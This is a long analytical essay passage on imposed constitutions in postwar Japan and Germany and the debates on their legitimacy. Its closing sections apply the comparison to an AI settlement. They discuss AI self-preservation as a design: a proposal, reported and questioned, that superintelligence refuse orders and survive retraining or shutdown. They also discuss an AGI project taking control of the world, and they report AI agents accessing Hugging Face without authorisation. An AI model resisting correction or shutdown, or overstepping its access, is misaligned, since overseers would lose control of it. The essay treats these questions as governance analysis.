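East Germany is a closer comparison for West Germany because the two states shared a national history and began in the same year. Its constitution of October 1949 borrowed heavily from the Weimar constitution and promised free speech, the right to strike and the right to emigrate. Soviet troops crushed a workers' uprising in June 1953, and in August 1961 the government began building the Berlin Wall even though the constitution still promised the right to emigrate. The constitution remained in force until 1968, so it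 too outlived the average occupation constitution, and its replacement lasted another 22 years.

In February 1961, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer gave up his television channel because West Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against him. Both German constitutions were then eleven years old, and both countries had large foreign armies on their soil, but only West Germans could use their constitution against the government. Once the Soviet Union stopped enforcing the East German order, East Germans voted for parties that wanted to end it.

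East Germany also had most of the domestic advantages that scholars credit for West Germany's success, including industry, an experienced administration, little ethnic division and a memory of parliamentary government. These advantages did not produce a democracy under an occupier that did not want one. A study that looks only at occupiers who tried to build democracies may therefore understate how much the occupier matters.

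### Studies of imposed regime change

Related research examines what happens after outsiders overthrow a government. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, gives the usual definition of foreign-imposed regime change, in which one state removes another's effective leader by force or threat and the target remains formally sovereign. Many such interventions produce no constitution, and these studies measure whether democracy appears or survives rather than how long a constitution lasts.

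Andrew Enterline and Michael Greig studied 41 attempts over about two centuries to impose democracy on another country. *Lessons in Forced Democracy*, a 2007 *Washington Post* article by Shankar Vedantam, described the study before it was published. About a third of the imposed democracies failed within ten years. Strong ones that survived twenty or thirty years, such as Germany's and Japan's, seemed to last indefinitely, but three-quarters of the weak ones, which held elections without solid civic institutions, failed within thirty years. According to the international relations website E-IR, the version published in 2008 used data from 1800 to 1994 and found that 30 per cent failed in the first ten years and another 30 per cent in the next forty.

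If both percentages refer to the original group, the yearly risk of failure fell from about 3.5 per cent in the first decade to about 1.4 per cent afterwards. The risk may have fallen because people got used to imposed democracies, or only because the weak democracies collapsed early and left the strong ones behind. Vedantam's figures on strong and weak democracies fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. For Japan and West Germany, the polls are better evidence that acceptance grew, because they show opinion changing within each country.

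All these studies face selection effects, because interveners choose where to try. Suppose that 20 per cent of poor countries and 60 per cent of rich ones become democratic whatever outsiders do. If eight out of ten interventions take place in poor countries, 28 per cent of the targets will become democratic. If the other countries are half rich and half poor, 40 per cent of them will. Intervention would appear to hurt democracy although it has no effect in this example, and it would appear to help if interveners preferred rich countries.

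In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Monten and Downes tried to correct for this by matching countries that had gone through regime change with otherwise similar countries that had not. Their dataset contained 107 regime changes since 1816 (coincidentally the same as the number of occupations in the constitutional study), and their statistical tests used seventy from the twentieth century.

Peceny, who reviewed the article, explains that across all 6,618 observations, regime change was followed by more democracy when the intervener also worked to build democratic institutions, for example by sponsoring elections. Among matched countries, the relationship was significant only at the 10 per cent level, which means that chance alone could produce a result that strong as often as one time in ten. Researchers usually want no more than one in twenty. The matched result therefore leaves open whether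 building institutions helps.

The two researchers summarised their findings in International Security's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* (2012). On average, the target countries became hardly more democratic than similar countries that nobody had invaded. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies. The worst results came from replacing a leader and leaving the rest of the regime alone, as the United States did in Iran in 1953 by backing the coup that restored the Shah's power. Building institutions helped only in countries that were already economically developed, fairly homogeneous and experienced in representative government.

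They call the result a paradox, because weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow but the least likely to become democratic afterwards. They also caution against counting France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1945 as successes, since the Allies restored democracy there rather than creating it. By the same reasoning, Austria is not among the best cases of imposed constitutions.

Peceny doubts that the dataset is broad enough. It excludes civil war settlements, such as Dayton, and UN missions that left democracies behind. It also excludes countries such as El Salvador, where the United States pressed an allied government to liberalise without removing its leader. The dataset may therefore miss successes. But it also omits failed attempts, including American support for rebels in Angola, and Peceny suspects that a wider sample would produce much the same result.

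The number of imposed democracies depends heavily on the definition. In *L'imposition de la démocratie a-t-elle été l'exception ou la règle depuis 1945 ?*, Éthier (2010) contrasts the political scientist Philippe Schmitter's claim that only five democracies have been imposed since 1945 with the possibility that foreign imposition was behind two-thirds of democracies. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which cases they cover.

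The later work mostly supports the importance of domestic conditions. Greig and Enterline (2014), in *The Durability of Imposed Democracy*, applied survival analysis to twentieth-century cases. They found that ethnic divisions, economic development and earlier democratic experience strongly affected how long an imposed democracy lasted, while the imposing state's policies had only a modest effect. Their sample includes only imposed democracies, so it cannot show how much it matters whether the occupier wants democracy, which was the difference between the two Germanys.

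Other researchers have studied violence after regime change. Goran Peic and Dan Reiter found that regime change imposed after a war between states makes civil war eight times more likely, according to another E-IR article. Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work* reports that more than 40 per cent of states with an imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years. The 40 per cent figure is harder to interpret because it includes fighting that was part of the overthrow itself, and many of the targets were already unstable.

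In *Catastrophic Success* (2021), Downes gives two reasons for such violence. Overthrowing a government can break up its army and send armed men into the countryside, and a leader installed by foreigners has to please both them and his own people, who usually want different things. Japan largely avoided both dangers. MacArthur disbanded its army after it had obeyed the emperor's order to surrender, and its prime ministers came from the country's existing elite. Yoshida had to satisfy both the Americans and the Japanese, but the Americans and most of the public wanted similar things from the constitution.

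### Conditions that favour endurance

West Germany and Japan were both industrial nations with long experience of central administration. Both had suffered total defeat, came under American protection, and then enjoyed two decades of rapid growth. With so few successful imposed constitutions, no statistical method can determine how much each of these factors contributed. Using the results to explain the two countries is also somewhat circular, since their success is part of the data behind those results.

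In the table, "strong" means that at least two of the statistical studies agree, "moderate" means that one broad study and some cases support the condition, and "weak" means that the support comes mainly from theory or from conflicting cases. The grades for wealth, ethnic division and earlier experience are based on studies of democracy, so they apply to constitutions only by extension.

| Condition | Support | Evidence and difficulties |
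|---|---|---|
| Earlier statehood and constitutional experience | Strong | Monten and Downes and Greig and Enterline both find that earlier representative government helps. The evidence on statehood comes mainly from comparing Japan with Iraq. |
| Wealth | Strong | The same two studies agree. Germany and Japan were in ruins in 1945, so skills and industrial experience probably mattered more than current income. |
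| Low ethnic division | Strong | The same two studies agree, and Elkins and colleagues find that constitutions in divided countries end sooner. India is a large exception. |
| A text that can be changed | Moderate | The 2009 book finds that flexible constitutions last longer, and Germany amends the Basic Law often. Japan managed through reinterpretation. |
| Local co-authors | Moderate | The 2009 book finds that inclusion helps, and West Germany fits. Afghans wrote most of a constitution that collapsed, while the Japanese wrote much less of one that lasted. |
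| Losers with a stake | Weak | The theory is plausible and fits Japan before 1990, but the forecast based on it failed. Researchers can also find such a stake too easily in hindsight. |
| An occupier that leaves | Weak | Many constitutions fall when the occupier goes. Cuba and Bosnia suggest that a permanent guardian discourages compromise, and only departure shows whether people will keep the constitution without one. |

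## Whether later acceptance makes an imposed constitution legitimate

Japanese lawyers were debating whether their new constitution was legitimate before it took effect. The draft that the government published in March 1946 made the people sovereign, but nobody could explain how they had become sovereign, since the emperor had not granted them that power and they had not seized it. Scholars first looked for an answer in how the constitution was made, and later in how well it worked.

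### The August Revolution theory

Toshiyoshi Miyazawa, a professor of constitutional law at the University of Tokyo, had served on the Matsumoto committee, whose draft left the emperor sovereign. In May 1946 he published an article defending the government's very different new draft. Mori sets out Miyazawa's reasoning in *Disputes about the Legitimacy of the “New” Democratic Constitution in Postwar Japan*.

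The government was presenting the constitution as an amendment to the Meiji Constitution, but Miyazawa thought no amendment could transfer sovereignty from the emperor to the people, as the draft did. The power to amend a constitution comes from the sovereign, he reasoned, so nobody can use it to replace the sovereign.

Miyazawa's solution was to date the change in sovereignty to August 1945, when Japan accepted the Potsdam Declaration. The Declaration called for a government in accordance with the "freely expressed will of the Japanese people", which he read as a demand for popular sovereignty. By accepting it, Japan accepted a principle that contradicted the basis of the Meiji Constitution. In his view this was a legal revolution, even though there had been no uprising. On this reading, the people already held sovereignty in 1946 and could adopt a constitution based on it.

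The government did not use this argument in the Diet. It claimed instead that the Meiji Constitution's amendment clause had no limits and so allowed a complete replacement. Most constitutional scholars nevertheless adopted Miyazawa's theory, because it marked a clean break with the emperor's rule. His colleague Tomoo Otaka disliked the theory because of that break. He doubted that the Japanese would keep a constitution based on such an unfamiliar idea, and proposed that justice, which he called *nomos*, had always stood above both emperor and people. Miyazawa replied that someone still has to decide what justice requires. The emperor had once decided this and the people now did, and Miyazawa wanted the Japanese to face that change.

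The theory's weak point is its reading of the Potsdam Declaration, which called for democratic government but did not make clear that sovereignty had to pass from the emperor to the people. In August 1945, neither Japan's leaders nor Miyazawa thought the country was giving up the emperor's sovereignty. On 19 October, Miyazawa wrote in the *Mainichi* that Japan could meet the Potsdam terms without amending the Meiji Constitution. He proposed the theory only after he had seen the draft constitution, which needed it as a justification.

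Critics call the August Revolution theory a fiction that hides the occupier's role. It credits the Japanese people with a revolution in August 1945, when most of them only listened to the emperor announce the surrender. It hardly mentions SCAP, which made the decisions in February 1946. Once the Japanese learned who had drafted the constitution, conservatives also argued that imposing it exceeded the Potsdam terms.

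Mori instead objects that Miyazawa's theory concealed the real revolution. He thinks it took place in 1946, while the Diet was debating the bill, but Miyazawa held that everything had been settled the summer before. If a scholar as prominent as Miyazawa had called the draft a legally impossible change and asked the Japanese whether they were ready to support it, there would have been much more opposition, but the public would have known that it was deciding something. Mori suspects that the theory helped conservatives who had supported the constitution in 1946 to disown it a few years later. He prefers the view of Koji Sato, formerly of Kyoto University, that the Meiji Constitution stayed in force after the surrender and that the people's will to replace it became clear during the debates. Sato's date is more believable than Miyazawa's, but he still has to infer the people's will from debates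 in a Diet that could not reject SCAP's basic principles.

*Imposed Revolution?* (2024) argues that the Potsdam Declaration imposed the revolution, and did so legitimately, because the Japanese government accepted the Declaration on Japan's defeat. Although this defence gives the occupier a clearer role than Miyazawa's version does, it bases the constitution's authority on a promise by the emperor's ministers. Such a promise can bind a state in international law, but it does not show that the people chose anything.

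The constitutional scholar Yasuo Hasebe is not troubled by the fiction. In his review of the book *Making We the People* (2016), he treats Miyazawa's theory as a tentative way to reconcile the emperor's edict, which called the constitution a revision of the old one, with the preamble, in which the people establish it. Hasebe compares the preamble to the belief that the British people brought about the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which began with a Dutch invasion.

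Miyazawa himself apparently stopped relying on the theory. In 1957, when conservatives were calling the constitution invalid, he answered that a constitution is legitimate, regardless of how it came about, if it guarantees freedom and a minimum standard of existence for everyone.

### Raz and legitimacy through practice

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave this idea a more general basis. In a remark that Hasebe quotes, he wrote that constitutions are valid "just because they are there, enshrined in the practice of their countries". For Raz, this holds whatever authority their authors had, provided the constitutions work and stay within the limits that morality sets.

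Harel and Shinar (2022), in *Two concepts of constitutional legitimacy*, explain the theory behind this, in which law has authority when it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People have good reason to live under a settled government that protects their rights, but many different governments would do. For example, morality does not determine whether a parliament should have one chamber or two. People need one answer that everyone follows, and the constitution already in force supplies it. The American political scientist Russell Hardin reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a constitution to a coordination device, which needs people to go along with it even if they never agreed to it.

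This position is strong because it treats native and foreign authors alike. Nobody now alive voted on the U.S. Constitution, so if its authority came only from its authors' mandate, living Americans would have as much reason to doubt it as the Japanese have to doubt theirs. The position also explains why historians cannot destroy a constitution's authority by finding a flaw in how it began.

Raz's argument depends heavily on which moral limits a constitution must respect. One is basic rights, which rules out Hungary's 1949 constitution however long it lasted. If people must also be able to govern themselves, his view is closer to the theory of constituent power than it first appears. Hasebe suggests that a federation, or even a foreign contractor, might coordinate a society better than a sovereign nation does. That would make a well-run colony legitimate, which most people would count against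 the argument. But he also holds that a government must answer to its people's interests and aspirations, so its constitution has to let them change it. The Japanese and West German constitutions did so once the occupiers had given up their vetoes, and Raz's argument is most persuasive for the years after that.

### Whether every constitution is imposed

Law argues that constitution-making always involves many authors and some coercion, and always leaves some people on the losing side or shut out altogether. He concludes that "imposed" and "unimposed" are a false dichotomy and that calling a constitution "imposed" explains nothing.

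In *To make “We the People”* (2010), Hahm and Kim, a constitutional scholar and a political theorist, compare the foundings of postwar Japan and South Korea. They deny that a sovereign people with clear boundaries exists before a constitution or apart from outside influence. They argue that in both countries, constitutional politics formed the people in whose name the constitution was written.

One of their examples is the Japanese election law of December 1945, which gave women the vote but took it away from former colonial subjects, including Koreans living in Japan. The government thus decided who belonged to "the Japanese people" before they elected the Diet that passed the constitution. Hasebe thinks the exclusion was mostly a practical consequence of Japan losing its colonies, though he concedes that the Potsdam terms did not require it for those living on the main islands. South Korea's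 founders also had to construct a people. The assembly of 1948 traced the new republic to the protests of 1 March 1919 against Japanese rule, to give its constitution a Korean origin.

These arguments are effective against anyone who thinks that any foreign involvement makes a constitution illegitimate, but they don't show that imposition is harmless. Even if every constitution is partly imposed, some are much more imposed than others, and Japan's in 1946 was much more imposed than West Germany's in 1949. A Bavarian deputy who opposed the Basic Law was outvoted by other Germans who would also have to live under it, while the Japanese cabinet had no vote and was overruled by officers who would soon go home. And even if the Japanese people did not exist as a constitutional author before 1946, SCAP could have consulted the millions of individuals who lived there.

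### What a people may lack if others made its constitution

Preuss objects to how the imposer treats people. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative and positive freedom. People are free in the negative sense when nobody stands in their way. An outsider who wants to free people from a ruler they accept has to appeal to positive freedom and claim to know their true interests better than they do, as parents do when they educate a child. But people must be adults to bind themselves, so whoever imposes a constitution treats its citizens as children. Later approval does not change how the imposer treated them at the time.

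Preuss adds the practical worry that people who have not freed themselves may lack the motive and energy to keep what others give them. He associates this worry with John Stuart Mill, who held that people can enjoy only a freedom they have won themselves. Preuss concludes that a constitution's authority comes largely from the process that produced it and less from its content.

His best example makes this conclusion hard to defend. He grants that no German constituent power ever approved the Basic Law, but also that the great majority of Germans consider it perfectly legitimate and that its origin seems to have mattered less than constitutional theory predicts. He can hold both views because he thinks the Allies did not really impose the Basic Law, which makes Japan a harder test.

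Japanese conservatives say that the country's democracy rests on a text the people did not write. Someone who liked the text could make the same complaint, but many conservatives also dislike its pacifism and broad guarantees of rights, which they think are there only because foreigners insisted. Mori points out that an argument from the constitution's content, like Miyazawa's of 1957, therefore cannot satisfy them. Mori, who defends the constitution, thinks the loss is instead that the Japanese forgot they were responsible for adopting it.

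Imposition may also make a constitution harder to interpret. *Legal Theology in Imposed Constitutionalism* argues that nobody can interpret an imposed text by its original purpose, and that imposition denies a people's right of self-determination. For example, a Japanese judge who looked for the original purpose of Article 9 might find that it was MacArthur's. Harel and Shinar respond by connecting interpretation by original meaning with constitutions that claim to express a nation's will, such as the American one. A constitution that claims to be just can be interpreted without relying on original meaning, and German lawyers do this well enough.

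Practice can supply some of what these critics find missing. Japanese citizens showed the energy Mill wrote about when they brought down Kishi in 1960, and courts and governments have given both texts a settled meaning. But the critics are right that practice cannot turn SCAP's decisions into ones the Japanese made themselves. Whether this gives anyone now a reason to disobey the constitution, or only a reason to hold a vote on it, remains open. The second seems more plausible, because a vote would directly address the complaint, while disobedience would set aside rules that most Japanese want to keep.

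### Imposition with consent

A country can also choose to give outsiders power over its constitution. Albert (2017), in *Constitutions Imposed with Consent?*, calls a constitution heteronomous if an external actor creates, governs or adapts it. The usual examples come from war and conquest, but Albert adds constitutions that outsiders amend, adjudicate or interpret with the people's consent.

Until 1982 the British Parliament passed the main amendments to Canada's constitution, at Canada's request, because Canadians had not agreed on how to amend it themselves. Several Caribbean states still send their final appeals to judges in London, and in 2018 Grenada's voters rejected a proposal to transfer theirs to a regional court.

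These cases suggest that foreign involvement does not by itself make a constitution illegitimate. Canadians and Grenadians kept the arrangement while they were free to end it. The Japanese and West Germans got the same choice only after the occupiers had settled the main questions. Albert contrasts his cases with constitutions imposed in war, so his work does not support the idea that consent given years later counts as if it had been given at the start. It does suggest that the postwar constitutions began to resemble chosen arrangements once people became free to leave them.

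### Four claims about acceptance

People who cite Japan and West Germany as precedents may be making any of four claims, and each needs different premises.

| Claim | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Acceptance shows that the order is good | People understand what they are accepting, can compare it with alternatives, and can reject it without fear |
| Acceptance makes the order legitimate now | Authority can begin later than the order does; the order respects basic rights, and people can change it |
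| Acceptance excuses the original act | The people who accept are the ones the imposers wronged, and accepting the result also pardons the method |
| Expected acceptance permits imposing an order | Outsiders can predict acceptance reliably, the prediction carries as much moral weight as acceptance itself, and nobody can ask the people first |

Acceptance is some evidence that a political order is good, but it is fallible, since many Germans accepted Hitler's government in the 1930s. It counts for more in Japan after 1952, when newspapers could print arguments against the constitution and the governing party was making them. Even so, the Japanese could mainly compare their constitution with the Meiji one and with conservative proposals for revision, so their preference shows only that it was better than those.

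The claim that the two constitutions are legitimate now has the broadest support. People who think authority comes from consent can point to the decades in which free citizens kept the constitutions, and those who follow Raz can point to a working practice within moral limits. Neither argument justifies the original imposition, because consent has authority only from the time people give it, and a practice has to exist before it can justify anything. The imposers therefore need some other justification for the period between imposition and acceptance, which lasted between ten and thirty years in Japan and West Germany by the stricter measures of acceptance.

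The law of agency is the best model for excusing the original act. If someone signs a contract in another person's name without permission, the person named can later ratify it, and the law then treats the signature as authorised from the beginning. The preamble of Japan's constitution is likewise written in the people's name. But ratification normally requires the person to know the important facts and be free to refuse. Censors hid SCAP's authorship until the occupation ended, and by the time polls showed a clear majority for keeping Article 9, some of the adults of 1946 had died. Their grandchildren cannot forgive SCAP on their behalf, even if they approve of the constitution themselves. Many Japanese who like the constitution still think the Americans should not have written it.

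The claim that expected acceptance permits imposition is the one that would matter to anyone planning a new order, but it does not follow from the claims about goodness or present legitimacy. A couple whose parents forced them to marry may grow fond of each other, and their marriage may become as good and as binding as any other, but this does not mean that parents may force a marriage because they expect that outcome. Similarly, even if an order will be legitimate once people come to accept it, it does not follow that anyone may impose it before then.

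A forecast of acceptance is also a poor substitute for acceptance itself, because the imposer makes the forecast. Imposers tend to be confident, as the Bush administration was in 2003, but most occupation constitutions have not lasted. An imposer who controls the schools and the press can help the forecast come true, so having to predict acceptance hardly restrains him.

Expected consent can sometimes justify acting. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because she expects the patient to agree afterwards, but only while the need is urgent and the patient cannot answer. The Japanese and Germans could answer, since Japan held a general election two months after SCAP wrote its draft, and the Allies themselves proposed a referendum in West Germany. The better defence of MacArthur is Law's argument that the Japanese public already wanted the main reforms in 1946. It relies on what people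 wanted at the time rather than on a prediction of what their children would accept.

### Whether the constitutions formed their own supporters

One reason to distrust later approval is that a constitution shapes the people who judge it. Children learn it at school, careers depend on its institutions, and after thirty years few people remember anything else. Harel and Shinar say the Basic Law worked this way, perhaps by design. Its drafters hoped Germans would come to share its values, so that it would eventually represent them. They did not want it to reflect Germans as they were in 1949, after Nazism had corrupted the nation.

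If the Basic Law's framers meant it to win Germans over, German approval today is partly the effect they intended, so it cannot also be independent proof that they were right. Harel and Shinar see the Basic Law's early legitimacy as resting on its justice, which means that someone had to judge its content before Germans agreed with it. That raises Preuss's worry about treating citizens as children. The worry is smaller in West Germany's case because the people who made that judgment were mainly other Germans.

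Every lasting political order shapes its citizens' views. Japanese schoolchildren before 1945 learned loyalty to the emperor from an imperial rescript of 1890, so their attachment to the Meiji Constitution was no more independent than their children's attachment to its successor. If all approval influenced by upbringing were discounted, there would be none left to count. A fairer test is whether people could hear arguments against the order while it was shaping their views.

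Japan does well on this test. The governing party wanted to revise the constitution, and from the 1950s its ministers ran the ministry that approved school textbooks. Although this gave conservatives unusual influence over what children learned, the public still opposed changing Article 9. East Germany's government controlled schools and newspapers for forty years, yet voters rejected the system at the first free election, which suggests that a political order cannot simply manufacture support. The objection does not refute the claim that the two constitutions are legitimate now, but it makes public approval weaker evidence that they are good. It most weakens the case of a planner who counts on acceptance that he intends to produce.

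### Purged and censored opponents

The occupiers also removed many of the people most likely to object. SCAP barred roughly 200,000 Japanese from public office, including Ichiro Hatoyama, who lost his chance to become prime minister in May 1946, a month before the constitution bill went to the Diet. In West Germany the Allies licensed political parties and, as Preuss notes, excluded the forces of the old Nazi system.

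If opponents could not speak or stand for office, the votes of 1946 and 1949 are weaker evidence of what the whole population wanted. Defenders answer that many of those purged had helped run dictatorships, and that a democracy need not let such people help design it. This is a good reason to exclude them from office for a time, but the remaining votes still cannot be counted as unanimous. SCAP's censorship also silenced people who had no part in the old regime.

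In Japan the purged politicians returned to politics, and two became prime minister, Hatoyama in 1954 and Kishi in 1957. Both used the advantages of office to campaign for revising the constitution, and both failed. Acceptance after their return is therefore much better evidence than the votes of 1946. The West German case is less clear because the country's own court banned two parties in the 1950s, but the far right could still run in 1969 and lost. In both countries the evidence improves over time, which supports the claim that the constitutions are legitimate now but not the claim that the original exclusion was excusable.

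### The argument from prior aggression

Japan and Germany had both started wars of conquest, which offers a justification for outside rule that does not depend on acceptance. A state that attacks its neighbours gives them a right to defend themselves, and defence may include preventing it from attacking again. If its constitution helped to cause the war, the victors may insist on changing it.

The law of the time partly recognized this argument. Article 107 of the UN Charter made exceptions for action against the "enemy states" of the war, so Germany and Japan could not rely on the Charter as other states could. Preuss adds that it is not fully clear whether these exceptions limited the two countries' right of self-determination.

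Even if the argument works, it justifies imposing only what safety requires. That easily includes disarming Japan and ending the armed forces' independence from the cabinet. It can also include free elections and a free press, on the theory that voters would have restrained the army. The argument is harder to extend to marriage rules or the division of West German taxes, however desirable the results.

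It also treats a population as responsible for what its government did. Japanese women could not vote until after the war, and many Germans had opposed Hitler or were children when he took power. The usual reply is that outside rule is meant to protect others, not to punish, so people may have to bear it without deserving it, as they bear a blockade. That may justify an occupation of several years, but it does not justify binding people who were not yet born unless they can change the rules later.

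Under this argument, the victims of aggression also have the strongest rights. China and the Philippines, which Japan had invaded, had seats on the Far Eastern Commission, but SCAP hurried to finish its draft before the Commission could begin work. Korea, which Japan had ruled for 35 years, had no seat. Japan's aggression therefore better justifies a settlement that the attacked countries helped to write than one written by a single occupier's staff. The argument does not support imposing a political order on people who have attacked nobody, since they have done nothing to weaken their claim to govern themselves.

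## Whether the same conditions could hold for an AI settlement

Japan and Germany had waged wars of conquest. Japan and West Germany kept working administrations after the war, and their occupiers gave up control within ten years. An AI settlement would apply mostly to people who have attacked nobody, and its enforcer might never have to give up control.

Writers on AI governance mention the postwar occupations only in passing, if at all, and none appears to have worked through the comparison. Researchers who studied occupation constitutions did not set out to answer questions about AI, so applying the historical conditions to it is an inference about technology that does not yet exist.

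### Who might impose a settlement

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could come to rule the world without anyone planning it. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

If developers can make AGI follow rules reliably, the project that builds it has to decide which rules. The obvious choice is to give the project's own governing board the last word, including the power to change the rules later. AGI might then speed up AI research so much that the project soon had superintelligence, far beyond human ability, while its rivals did not. With it, the project could automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from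 developing superintelligence. Other governments would have only the power that the project chose to leave them.

Forethought calls the idea that an AI project could end up governing the world speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outsiders. A private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries might hold back a government project by threatening war or withholding components for making chips.

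A leading state or coalition could also impose a narrower settlement that only forces other countries to stop building more powerful AI. It could cut off their chips, sabotage or bomb their data centres, and use AI to look for hidden projects. Those countries might keep their laws and elections and lose only the right to build such AI. This would resemble Article 9 more than the whole of Japan's 1946 constitution.

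An AI developer could set rules for everyone without using force. AI companies write documents, called constitutions or model specifications, that set out how their systems should behave and which requests to refuse. If most offices, schools and ministries came to depend on a few companies' systems, these documents would limit what people could do much as laws do, though no legislature had passed them. Forethought expects a privately built AGI to answer either to the chief executive or to the company's governance, which would at best leave power with its largest shareholders. However, "imposed" is too strong a word as long as people can switch to a competitor with different rules.

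### Agreements made in 2026

The main efforts of 2026 relied on consent, at least among participants. On 29 September President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, keep an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), it has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry.

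CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met with officials again on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to compare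 ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI regulation at the meeting, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on their relations.

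The accord and the dialogue are voluntary, so they are not imposed settlements. They would also do little to stop a company or government that changed its mind. The consent of six companies is not the same as the consent of the people who use or compete with their systems. A strict agreement between the United States and China would look imposed to people in Indonesia or Kenya. The American chip curbs are already coercive, since the foreign buyers they restrict have no vote on them.

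### Earlier aggression

Japanese and German aggression gave the Allies a justification for outside rule that did not depend on later acceptance. An AI settlement would lack that justification, because most governments are not building advanced AI, let alone attacking anyone with it.

A defender could widen the argument to cover countries that mean no harm. A country that trains a system it cannot control still endangers others, and they may be entitled to stop it, as they might stop it from running an unsafe reactor on their border. This could justify restraining the few projects that build the most capable systems.

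But those projects belong to the companies and countries most likely to impose a settlement. Baker Botts links an American investigation of several leading AI companies to a series of security breaches by AI agents, systems that act on their own. In the best-known case, in July 2026, many agents accessed the platform Hugging Face without authorisation. The Allies had at least fought the countries whose constitutions they influenced, but in an AI settlement, the company or country responsible for much of the danger could write the rules for everyone else.

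### Rivals and voters

West Germans won concessions partly because the three military governors disagreed and each answered to an elected government at home. In Japan, SCAP had fewer restraints but still worried about the Far Eastern Commission.

Rivals could also restrain an AI power, at least for a time. Forethought's newsletter published a plan for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence, but thinks the United States needs these countries' help to beat China. They could supply chips and chip-making equipment only in return for access to the best American systems, and threaten to sell to China if the United States refused. They could also host data centres and buy shares in AI companies. Later they might demand switches to disable American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

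The author warns that this leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead. Japan and West Germany gained leverage after the war because they recovered and the Cold War made them valuable allies. By 1955 the Western powers wanted West German soldiers in NATO. An AI power might need its allies less every year, as its own systems replaced their factories and researchers. The plan also acknowledges a risk in keeping rivals strong, since several competing powers are more likely to fight or to rush dangerous technology.

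Voters are a weaker restraint because voters in the imposing country do not live under the rules it imposes. They may still object to the expense or to casualties, but enforcement by machines would involve little of either. A company has no voters, and Forethought warns that a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board. Forethought prefers a project run by several governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

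### Local co-authors and existing institutions

The institutions for an AI settlement would be easier to provide than the co-authors. Most countries have ministries, courts and regulators that could license data centres or keep track of chips. Unlike Iraq's constitution, a limit on AI training would not require anyone to build a state.

Forethought would have a coalition of democracies govern the project, with each country given a fixed number of votes based partly on its size. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the coalition, only 31 per cent agreed.

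Its other argument is that replacing one ruler with a coalition representing a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Forethought uses these ratios to compare the variety of moral views among those in charge, which is reasonable, but they are a poor guide to legitimacy. If the coalition represented 800 million people, the other 7.2 billion would have no vote, and by the standard of constituent power each of them could make the same complaint as the Japanese in 1946.

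Forethought would give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Otherwise, it fears, they might steal the models, neglect safety in order to catch up, or launch military strikes. The fear is reasonable, given that the Taliban waged an insurgency after the Bonn conference left them out. An excluded country with nuclear weapons could do far more damage, and benefits alone may not satisfy it. In Iraq, the promise of a chance to amend the constitution won over a large Sunni party.

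### Resistance once AI can replace soldiers and officials

Kishi could not send troops against the protesters of 1960 because the head of the Defense Agency refused. A ruler who depends on people to carry out his orders must consider that they may refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, police and tax officials, the ruler would no longer need their cooperation. Strikes would also hurt him less, because the economy could run without the strikers.

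Weingast's game can show how much this matters. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but joint resistance, which always succeeded before, now succeeds only with probability *q*. A group that resists gets 7 if resistance succeeds and 4 if it fails. If the other group resists with probability *p*, resisting is worth 4 + 3*pq* on average. Giving in is still worth 5, so a group resists only if *pq* is greater than one third.

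| Chance that joint resistance succeeds (*q*) | How likely the other group must be to resist (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 33% |
| 67% | more than 50% |
| 50% | more than 67% |
| 40% | more than 83% |
| 33% or less | no probability is high enough |

A clear constitution raises *p* but does not change *q*. When *q* falls to one third, the constitution stops being self-enforcing even if everyone knows the text and wants to defend it. The one-third threshold comes from invented payoffs, but some threshold exists whenever people lose something by resisting.

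AI might also take over the role of the official who refuses. The plan for middle powers proposes that superintelligence should refuse to help the United States or China crush other countries. To be binding, this refusal would have to survive anything the United States tried, including retraining the system, switching it off, training a stronger one, changing the law or sending its army to destroy the data centres. The author compares checking such a guarantee to predicting who would win a civil war, and admits that handing over power to AI permanently might seem insane to Americans.

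The author thinks the more realistic path is to hand control gradually to systems that refuse such orders, with no clear point after which people could no longer take it back. That may be safer than a sudden transfer, but other countries would never know whether the guarantee had become binding, so they would have to keep their own defences.

### An imposer that leaves

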